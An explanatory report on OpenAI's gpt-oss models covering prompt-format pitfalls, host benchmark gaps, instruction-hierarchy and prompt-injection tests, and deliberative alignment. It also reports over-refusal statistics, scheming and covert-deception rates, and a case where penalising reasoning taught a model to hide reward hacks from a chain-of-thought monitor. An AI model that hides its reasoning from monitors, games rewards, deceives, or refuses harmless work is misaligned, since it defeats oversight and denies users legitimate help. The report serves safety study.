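Suppose the user now asks about tomorrow's weather. The software should delete the reasoning about the first question before the model receives this one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, a Chinese version of its guide to handling the raw chain of thought, the software removes all earlier analysis messages once the model has given a final answer, but may keep function calls on the commentary channel. If the model's last message was a tool call, the software keeps all the reasoning since the previous final answer until the model gives a new one.

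The deletion matches the models' training. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on multi-turn conversations after removing every chain of thought except the last. A conversation full of old reasoning would therefore be unlike the training data. OpenAI has not explained this choice, but saving space is a likely reason. The models can process at most 131,072 tokens at a time, and gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on six AIME problems, at over 20,000 tokens each, would nearly fill that limit.

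Deleting the model's reasoning partway through a task would hurt its performance. In the launch example where gpt-oss-120b made 28 browsing calls, it would have lost its reasoning about what it was looking for and what it had ruled out after each call. OpenAI describes the raw chain of thought as critical to tool-calling performance.

The deletion rule also affects how developers should fine-tune the models. Hugging Face recommends turning a conversation with four answers into four training examples. Each example ends with a different answer, includes the reasoning for that answer only, and trains the model only on that reasoning and answer. If developers trained on all four answers in a single example, the first three would have no reasoning attached, and the model would learn to answer without reasoning.

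### What happens when software gets the format wrong

When harmony was new, users in the discussion on OpenAI's Hugging Face page found several faults in the template that rendered conversations for gpt-oss-120b. It kept old reasoning before tool calls, omitted the constrain marker, and provided no way to include a preamble. A configuration file also didn't list the call marker as a stop signal, so the model kept writing after a tool call instead of waiting for the result. One user reported that it "kind of goes off the rails". A Hugging Face maintainer explained that the template followed the output of OpenAI's library because the specification had still been changing during development.

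Other failures appeared only in longer tasks. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent on Microsoft's Azure service that worked well when a question needed only a couple of tool calls. When a question needed about five or more, it sometimes produced a raw tool call as its final answer and stopped. *HarmonyError* records a different failure in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The model produced a return marker where vLLM's parser expected a start marker, which raised an error. Even a correct prompt therefore does not guarantee output that software can read.

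A host can also lose the reasoning between tool calls. If it does not return the reasoning to a developer who manages the conversation, the developer cannot send it back with the tool's result. *Standardized Reasoning Content* explains that most hosts offer an older OpenAI interface through which OpenAI itself does not return reasoning. Because there was no official standard, OpenAI asked hosts to adopt a convention from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many hosts.

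OpenAI published a guide to help hosts check their work. In introducing it, OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page warns that getting the models to perform as expected "might take some time". *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an accompanying compatibility test that checks details such as tool-calling templates. OpenAI also supplies software for running benchmarks, and another post by Willison (2025) shows how to use it to give a local copy of gpt-oss-20b the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, eight times each. Both kinds of test are useful because a host can score well in mathematics but still mishandle tool calls.

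In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same AIME problems through different hosts, with 32 runs at high effort for each. Willison reports a score of 93.3% for six hosts, 86.7% for Groq, 83.3% for Amazon and 80.0% for Azure. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft employee traced Azure's lower score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. This fits OpenAI's results, in which gpt-oss-120b also scored 80.0% at medium effort. After Microsoft fixed the problem, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

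Differences between hosts persisted a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared hosts with its own deployment of the official weights. On a tool-calling test, its deployment scored 37% and some hosts scored 22%, a gap it attributes to how hosts parse and format tool calls. Some hosts also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put ten of 15 hosts at 97% to 104% of the reference score. Google Vertex was lowest at 78%, followed by Together AI at 81%. This score averages tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts, so a host can score low for reasons other than rendering harmony incorrectly, such as limits on output length.

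Even OpenAI's published scores may depend on the software it used. After fixing a problem in how it handled harmony, the hosting company Fireworks AI reran several tool-calling benchmarks and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its own results by 5–10%. But Fireworks benefits from showing that its service performs well, and it acknowledges that differences in test set-up could explain the gap.

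Safety results can vary too. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that gpt-oss-20b's results on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two set-ups. The set-ups used different processors and software, so the cause is unclear. Even so, a safety score for gpt-oss needs to come with details of how the testers ran the model.

### Training the models to rank instructions

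A shop might use a developer message to restrict the model to questions about orders, and a customer might then tell the model to ignore that restriction. The model needs training to prioritize the shop's instruction, because labelling a message does not by itself give it authority.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages. It collected examples of conflicts between roles and supervised the models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The approach comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues.

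OpenAI has not published the examples or said how many it used. The word "supervised" suggests SFT, but OpenAI also says in the model card that it taught the hierarchy using deliberative alignment, its method of training models to reason about written policies. Outsiders cannot tell how much each method contributed.

OpenAI was mainly concerned with companies that host the models for other developers. Such a company can let each developer attach a developer message to every request from that developer's users. OpenAI recognised that developers might use these messages to circumvent the model's guardrails. The hierarchy lets the host set limits in the system message that developers should not be able to override, and lets developers set further limits for their users.

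OpenAI tested the hierarchy with user messages meant to override higher-priority instructions. In the system prompt extraction test, the user tries to obtain the exact text of the system message. In the prompt injection hijacking test, the user tries to make the model say "access granted", which the system message forbids unless a secret condition holds. The other tests place an instruction to protect a forbidden phrase or a secret password in either the system or the developer message. A perfect score is 1.

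| Test | Conflict | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt extraction | System and user | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Prompt injection hijacking | System and user | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Phrase protection | System and user | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Password protection | System and user | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Phrase protection | Developer and user | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
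| Password protection | Developer and user | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The biggest gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini is in system prompt extraction, where gpt-oss-120b failed 16.8% of the time and o4-mini failed 0.7%. On hijacking, the failure rates were 22.0% for gpt-oss-120b, 36.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 8.3% for o4-mini. These rates are high for a developer who wants to rely on the system message for security, since an attacker can try repeatedly.

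gpt-oss-120b came much closer to o4-mini at protecting phrases and passwords. When the password instruction was in the developer message, it did better, with 1.000 against 0.947. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts in each test, so it is hard to know whether a difference of that size is meaningful.

Hijacking may be harder than phrase protection because the model must judge whether a condition holds, and the user can try to deceive it. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780 on hijacking and 0.912 when the system message just banned a phrase. It is less clear why gpt-oss-20b protected the system prompt better than the larger model did.

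None of these tests involves a conflict between a system message and a developer message, so OpenAI published no direct evidence on whether the hierarchy stops developers from overriding a host's guardrails. Preventing such overrides was OpenAI's stated reason for the training.

OpenAI says that more research is needed to explain the shortfall. It notes that both gpt-oss models perform about as well as o4-mini against known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but are worse at stopping users from overriding system messages. If a developer discovers a new jailbreak and adds an instruction against it to the system message, that instruction may protect gpt-oss less well than o4-mini.

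Developers can also fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. This is an advantage over a closed model for an organisation with the necessary data and skills. It is less helpful to a small developer who chose gpt-oss because it was cheap and ready to use, or whose host offers only the standard version.

### Do the models keep to a system prompt?

*OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary use of the hierarchy, keeping an assistant to its assigned job. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a medical scheduler. Each prompt described what the assistant should and should not do, and gave rules for resisting manipulation and a standard reply to off-topic questions.

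The team wrote 50 suitable questions for each assistant and took 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They also had a Llama model disguise the off-topic questions as part of the assistant's job without changing their substance. A good assistant would answer the suitable questions and refuse the rest. These are the English results, as percentages.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Overall score |
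|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.5 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores poorly. For gpt-oss-120b, the acceptance rate is 99.3% and the average refusal rate is 58.1%, which gives an overall score of 73.3%.

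gpt-oss-120b answered about a fifth of the openly off-topic questions and gpt-oss-20b more than two fifths, even though the system prompts told them to refuse. Qwen-3 235B answered fewer than 1% while accepting almost as many suitable questions as gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss models did better than most against disguised questions, but still answered nearly two thirds of them. Mistral refused far more of these, at the cost of rejecting over a quarter of the suitable questions. In Hindi, gpt-oss-120b refused 56.2% of the disguised questions, compared with 35.8% in English.

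These results support OpenAI's finding that users can too easily override higher-ranking instructions. If Lei and colleagues used Hugging Face's standard template, their system prompts would have become developer messages, so the results would mostly concern the developer level.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a harmless but forbidden question has lost control, and that this signals a risk of more serious failures. The experiment does not establish that link. Answering a mathematics question does a clinic very little harm, and a model might ignore a restriction on topics but still refuse a dangerous request. The results are more worrying for a business that needs its assistant to follow detailed rules, such as those on refunds.

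Developers may be able to improve results without fine-tuning. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt's policy, Llama-3.3 70B improved by 41% and Qwen-3 30B by 27%. A similar reminder would be easy to try with gpt-oss.

### When one person writes every message

Whoever runs gpt-oss controls its highest-ranking instructions. A hosting company can write the system message, let its customers write developer messages, and restrict the public to user messages. The hierarchy is useful here because different people control different roles and the host's software prevents them from switching roles.

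Someone who runs gpt-oss on their own computer can write all of these messages, including the assistant's, and can delete any instruction in the system message that they don't want. In the Tokyo example, OpenAI's code supplies both the model's reasoning and its function call, and the model continues from them as it would from its own output. The hierarchy therefore cannot constrain the person running the model, though the model may still refuse a request because of its other safety training.

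The hierarchy could still protect that person from others. A web page that the model opens may contain hidden instructions, such as a command to send the user's private files to a stranger. These instructions arrive in a tool message, which ranks below everything the user has written. OpenAI says it used the hierarchy to help defend against such attacks, but the training conflicts it describes involve only system, developer and user messages. It published no results for hostile instructions in a tool message.

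## How was the safety training of the o-series carried over?

gpt-oss learned to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI developed for its o-series, the family of closed reasoning models that includes o1, o3 and o4-mini. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in a paper in December 2024. It teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies, so that the model can recall the relevant rule and apply it in its chain of thought before answering.

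### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's summary of the *Deliberative alignment* paper (2024) describes the training, which starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data.

1. OpenAI gathers prompts that raise safety questions and sorts them into categories, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. Each category has its own written policy on what the model may say.
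2. It puts the matching policy in the system message and has a reasoning model answer the prompt. With the policy in view, the model quotes and applies it in its CoT.
3. A grading model that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the bad ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the remaining examples and uses them for SFT. Each example now consists of the prompt, the CoT and the answer.
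5. In RL, the model answers more prompts, and the grading model uses the policy to score its responses.

The deletion in step 4 gets the policy into the weights. The CoT still quotes a rule that the prompt no longer contains, so the model can predict the quotation only by learning the rule. Researchers call this context distillation. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) credits Guan and colleagues with first using it to produce detailed safety reasoning, but objects that SFT then gives as much weight to reciting the rules as to analysing the request.

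A developer could instead include the policies in every prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that this slows responses and that the model may miss a rule in a long text. It would also be of little use for an open-weight model, because users can delete anything in the prompt more easily than they can remove a policy from the weights.

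### Reasoning about a borderline request

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request to o1. A user asks for an untraceable way to take payments on a pornographic website, "so the cops can't find me". The user writes the question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 to answer without printing the decoded text.

In its CoT, o1 decodes the question and notes that running such a site might be legal, but that the wish to hide from the police suggests otherwise. It then recalls the policy against helping with wrongdoing, concludes that the cipher is probably an attempt to get around that policy, and refuses in one sentence.

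gpt-oss reasons in a similar way. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, reproduce part of gpt-oss-20b's CoT on a request for help with equipping a drug laboratory. The model classes the request as disallowed and cites a policy called "Illicit behavior", a name that does not appear in the request. This is good evidence that OpenAI's policies, or at least their names and main rules, are in the weights.

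### How this differs from training on refusals alone

Earlier methods also relied on written policies, but only to decide which responses to reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the responses, while in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges them against written principles. In both, the model being trained never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI argues that this takes more data and that the model learns the boundaries poorly. For instance, a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing might also refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question from a test of over-refusal.

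A model without a chain of thought also has to refuse or comply as soon as it starts its reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens such a model writes. An attacker who can control those tokens can often get the model to complete a harmful answer.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. Improving at both is impressive, since a model can easily get better at one by getting worse at the other. But o1 was also more capable and reasoned before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

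Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI used it for o3, still taught the model to either comply or refuse. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail. o3 fully answered a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise. When the wording was slightly more suspicious, o3 cited a policy and refused. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

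For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore added a third option, a safe completion, which gives only as much help as the policy allows. In RL, one grader scores the response's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward, a bare refusal gets little, and a refusal that suggests a safe alternative can get more. Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The one trained to give safe completions was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest.

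### What gpt-oss shares with the o-series

In the model card, OpenAI says that it used deliberative alignment for gpt-oss and trained the models to follow its safety policies by default. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of how attackers might modify gpt-oss, adds that the company used its "latest safety algorithms and datasets" and cites the 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues. So the method and policies came from the o-series, and much of the data probably did too.

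The "latest" safety training probably did not include safe completions. OpenAI published its paper on safe completions six days after releasing gpt-oss, but does not mention the technique in the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI says in the card that it taught the models to "refuse on a wide range of content", which sounds like the older approach, in which a model either complies or refuses.

OpenAI has not published the internal policies used in training, the number of safety examples, or the share of harmless prompts among them. It says it did not directly supervise the models' CoT, even though deliberative alignment, as published in 2024, trains on CoTs during SFT. It has not explained how the two are compatible.

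OpenAI also has not said which model wrote the safety reasoning. Guan and colleagues trained a reasoning model on examples that the same model had produced. For gpt-oss, the examples may instead have come from the unnamed teacher model that OpenAI used for distillation.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested that arrangement with seven teacher models and six students, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. A more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training, even after RL. When a student answered a prompt unsafely, it often answered the same prompt safely on other attempts. Its internal state during the unsafe answers was closer to the original model's.

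The researchers used this pattern to filter answers, generating eight for each prompt and keeping the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. On three jailbreak tests, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, but scores on maths and general knowledge also fell by 8% and 11%. Outsiders cannot apply this filter to gpt-oss because it requires the unreleased model from before the safety training.

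### How safe are the models by default?

OpenAI tests the models by sending them requests for forbidden content and having a grading model check each response against the relevant policy. The score, called not_unsafe, is the share of responses in which the grader finds nothing that the policy forbids.

gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in all eight categories of OpenAI's standard test, and gpt-oss-20b scored between 0.947 and 1.000. o4-mini and the older GPT-4o did about as well. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is now too easy to show progress and plans to stop publishing it. Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses harder conversations that are closer to real use and often run over many turns.

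| Category | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | Lead of 120b over o4-mini | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment/threatening | 0.695 | 0.832 | +0.137 | 0.819 | 0.745 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.862 | 0.967 | +0.105 | 0.866 | 0.939 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.795 | 0.898 | +0.103 | 0.829 | 0.867 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.862 | 0.950 | +0.088 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.832 | 0.895 | +0.063 | 0.901 | 0.882 |
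| Sexual/illicit | 0.857 | 0.919 | +0.062 | 0.852 | 0.927 |
| Personal data | 0.847 | 0.888 | +0.041 | 0.921 | 0.860 |
| Illicit/non-violent | 0.658 | 0.692 | +0.034 | 0.656 | 0.573 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.901 | 0.910 | +0.009 | 0.899 | 0.735 |
| Extremism | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.919 |
| Illicit/violent | 0.845 | 0.817 | −0.028 | 0.744 | 0.633 |

gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the 11 categories and tied in extremism. It trailed only in illicit/violent, with 0.817 against 0.845. In the text of the model card, OpenAI mentions a shortfall in this category only for gpt-oss-20b, whose gap is much larger. The smaller model beat o4-mini in seven categories and trailed by 0.005 or less in three others.

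The larger model's shortfall may be noise. OpenAI does not say how many prompts each category contains, but the extremism category of the standard test had only 30 in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), so one response could change that score by more than 0.03.

Both models did worst on non-violent wrongdoing, where the grader judged almost a third of gpt-oss-120b's responses unsafe. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

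OpenAI found that the models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini in a test based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark. OpenAI inserts published jailbreaks into harmful requests and grades the responses in the same way. Across four categories, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.979 to 0.993, gpt-oss-20b 0.960 to 0.982, and o4-mini 0.974 to 0.991. Because the test uses published jailbreaks, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would resist future ones. OpenAI also reported o4-mini's results on jailbreaks collected from human testers, but it published no such results for gpt-oss.

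### What not_unsafe leaves out

These tests cannot detect over-refusal. Their metric, not_unsafe, measures only whether a response contains forbidden content, so a program that refused every message would get a perfect score on all of them.

OpenAI used to report a second score, not_overrefuse, which is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), o1 scored 0.93 and GPT-4o scored 0.91. In the later card for o3 and o4-mini, those models scored 0.84 and 0.81. So o4-mini, the model OpenAI mainly compares gpt-oss to, refused about a fifth of the harmless requests in that test.

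The gpt-oss model card contains no over-refusal test, so gpt-oss-120b's lead over o4-mini on the Production Benchmarks could come from better judgement, more frequent refusals, or both.

An independent study suggests that more frequent refusal is part of the explanation, at least for the smaller model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They took the harmful prompts from difficult tests because most models do well on the usual tests. gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the four, but it also refused 44.9% of the harmless ones, the highest rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was at the other extreme, complying with 86.9% of the harmful requests and refusing 6.0% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's safety training clearly had a strong effect on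 gpt-oss-20b, but on prompts like these the model often failed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The safeguards that stay with the host

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that gpt-oss offers developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The test scores broadly support this claim for the models themselves, but OpenAI's service adds several layers of protection around its closed models.

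A host's moderation filters can block a harmful request or response even when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also shows users of its o-series models a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. The o3 and o4-mini system card reports a not_unsafe score of 0.95 for the model that writes these summaries. With gpt-oss, OpenAI leaves any such filtering to the developer.

A host can also watch for patterns across many conversations. Someone who rewords a dangerous question fifty times may eventually get an answer from any model. A company that sees those attempts can close the account, but nobody else sees them when the model runs on a private computer.

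Finally, a company that hosts its model can fix problems after release. OpenAI notes in the o3 and o4-mini system card that its figures for o1 may differ from those at launch because it tested the latest version, so it evidently kept updating the model. If someone discovers a jailbreak that works on gpt-oss, OpenAI can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone install it. Wallace and colleagues write that this lack of "meaningful post-release interventions" led OpenAI to give more weight than in earlier releases to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models make possible.

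Companies that offer gpt-oss to the public can rebuild much of this protection, for example with gpt-oss-safeguard, the content-checking version that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), it checks content against a policy that the deployer supplies. This is nearly the reverse of deliberative alignment, because the policy stays in the prompt and the deployer can change it without retraining the model. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, gpt-oss-safeguard suits subtle cases where accuracy and explanations matter more than speed.

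Such tools help a business prevent misuse by its customers, but they don't stop someone who runs gpt-oss privately in order to misuse it, because that person has no reason to install a filter.

### What later research has found

Deliberative alignment can teach rules other than content policies. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on a short set of rules against deception. They then tested the models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Other researchers had built the test situations separately from the training data, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the right behaviour.

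The improvement was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. Some serious failures remained in the main tests. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which by itself made them behave better. The thirtyfold reduction therefore probably overstates the effect in real use.

Outside developers have had mixed results with similar methods. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1, a public set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning based on written policies. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 44.9% to 14.8%, but compliance with harmful ones rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data, refused far more of both harmless and harmful requests. The effect of this training depends heavily on the model's earlier training.

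Researchers also disagree about how much the written reasoning affects a model's decision to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and three other models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. For some prompts, different chains led to different outcomes, but gpt-oss-20b almost always made the same choice in all five answers from the same chain. On 32 prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the chain, gpt-oss-20b settled on a decision gradually. A small Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 often settled on one in its first sentence.

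Ri and colleagues found much less evidence of deliberation. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal state at the first token of the CoT. Given one request that gpt-oss-20b would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier could tell which was which about 94% of the time. In all four models they studied, the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the CoT. Turning reasoning off changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Reasoning mostly made gpt-oss-20b refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

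These findings are less contradictory than they seem. The model can easily tell whether most requests are harmful, so its decision is predictable before it starts writing. Yamaguchi and colleagues observed gradual decisions on prompts that they had selected because the outcome varied. The CoT probably matters only for the minority of requests that are borderline, where careful reasoning about a policy would be most useful.

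Deliberative alignment may have worked even where the written reasoning doesn't change the model's response. Training on thousands of explanations of a policy could teach a model to recognise a forbidden request immediately. Researchers would need a version of gpt-oss with the same reasoning training but ordinary refusal training to measure that effect, and OpenAI has not released one.

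## Why did OpenAI not train the chain of thought to look safe?

OpenAI wanted the chain of thought (CoT) to remain useful evidence of what gpt-oss is doing. In the model card, OpenAI says it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the CoT of either model, meaning it did not reward reasoning that looked safe or penalise reasoning that looked bad. It feared that such training would teach a model to keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

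A drawback of this decision is that the CoT can contain false statements and text that breaks OpenAI's content policies, and anyone who runs gpt-oss can read it.

### How a penalty can teach concealment

In CoT monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The text may reveal a plan before the model acts on it, or an intention that the finished work does not show. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

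A developer could also use the same monitor in training. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. It can attempt the problem honestly, which succeeds 30% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always succeeds. The developer subtracts 1 point whenever the CoT mentions tampering.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
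|---|---|---|
| Attempts the problem honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampers and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes open tampering less rewarding than honest work, but it doesn't fix the test that rewards tampering, so silent tampering still earns the most. If the model tampers without mentioning it, reinforcement learning (RL) will make that behaviour more likely. The model then still cheats, but the monitor no longer detects it.

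OpenAI had found earlier in 2025 that models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and continue to misbehave. In the model card, OpenAI cites this finding as one reason it did not train gpt-oss's chain of thought to look safe.

The other reason is a position paper that researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published in July 2025, three weeks before the release. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems that reason in human language give developers an unusual chance to spot an intention to misbehave. It acknowledges that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, and recommends using them alongside other safety methods. Because changes in training could easily destroy this chance, the paper asks leading developers to consider how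 their decisions affect monitorability.

### Google's accidental experiment

Google later published figures from a training run that accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for reward hacks (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related wording in the CoT fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

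As a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have made 126 by the end. The number it left unmentioned would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. Hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the other one. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because a model can discover more shortcuts during ordinary RL. The evidence also comes from one small run, though it agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

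### Does deliberative alignment contradict the decision?

gpt-oss learned its safety rules through deliberative alignment, which includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of reasoning about policy. Yet OpenAI says in the launch announcement that it put no "direct supervision" on the CoT. Training a model to imitate a written CoT is supervision in the ordinary sense of the word.

OpenAI probably means something narrower. In SFT, the model imitates reasoning the developer has already chosen, whereas in RL it can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts to earn a higher score, but only if the grader reads the CoT or another penalty depends on it. In its 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, OpenAI hid the CoT from the safety grader during RL to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

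In the launch announcement, OpenAI says its decision not to directly supervise gpt-oss's chain of thought follows its principles since the launch of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. But it also used deliberative alignment on o1, which included supervised fine-tuning on example chains of thought. OpenAI evidently does not count training a model to imitate such examples as direct supervision.

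Several kinds of training can affect the CoT, and OpenAI has ruled out only one of them clearly.

| Training | Effect on the CoT | Use in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on example reasoning | The model imitates its content and style | Very likely |
| RL that grades only the answer | Reasoning that leads to good answers becomes more common | Yes, at least for some tasks |
| RL that grades what the CoT says | The model learns which thoughts to write down | No, according to OpenAI |
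| RL that penalises length | The model writes less | Not stated |

Grading only the answer still changes the reasoning. If the model usually gives an acceptable answer after citing a policy, RL will make both the citation and the answer more likely. OpenAI's statements include the word "direct", so they don't rule out this indirect effect.

A length penalty is harder to classify. OpenAI may have used one to train the three levels of reasoning effort, as other developers have done. The penalty would depend on the amount of reasoning, not its content, but it could still make the CoT less informative. When the ByteDance-led team imitated gpt-oss's effort levels, its model learned to shorten the CoT and continue reasoning in the answer.

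SFT could also weaken monitoring if the examples all contain tidy, policy-abiding reasoning. The model might learn to write this way even when the text does not reflect how it reaches its answer. This risk seems smaller than that of an RL penalty, because imitation does not reward the model for getting past a monitor.

OpenAI says the RL graders for gpt-oss ignored the content of the CoT, but there is no other evidence for this, and outsiders cannot check it without the unreleased graders. The models tend to cite OpenAI policies by name, so training on examples of policy reasoning very likely shaped their CoT, even if the graders never penalized its content.

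### What a developer can do with the raw CoT

OpenAI does not show users the raw CoT in its own products. When it launched o1 in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the text. With gpt-oss, it gives developers the full raw CoT.

The harmony format makes monitoring fairly simple because it puts the reasoning in separate messages on the analysis channel. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who uses gpt-oss to illustrate this, notes that open-weight models' reasoning traces can be long and confusing, so a business with many users would probably need a second model to read them.

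Suppose a shop uses gpt-oss to handle refunds. Before issuing a refund the model requests, the shop's software could send the model's reasoning to a monitor. If the model wrote that it could not find the order and would make up a number, the software could block the refund and alert an employee. Checking only the refund request might miss this, since an invented order number can look genuine. The monitor adds cost and delay and may raise false alarms, so the shop might use it only for large refunds.

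OpenAI advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise the raw CoT before showing it to their users, because it may contain hallucinated or harmful content. Another reason, according to OpenAI's guide to handling the raw CoT, is that it may reveal rules the developer wanted to keep private. For instance, a model that has to protect a password may repeat the password while considering whether to reveal it.

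In a harmless example from the launch announcement, the instructions forbid gpt-oss-120b from saying the word "5" in any form and tell it to use a random decimal between 4 and 5 instead. A user then asks it to count to 5. In its CoT, the model uses the forbidden number repeatedly as it works out how to avoid it. Its answer counts to 4 and ends with "about 4.9".

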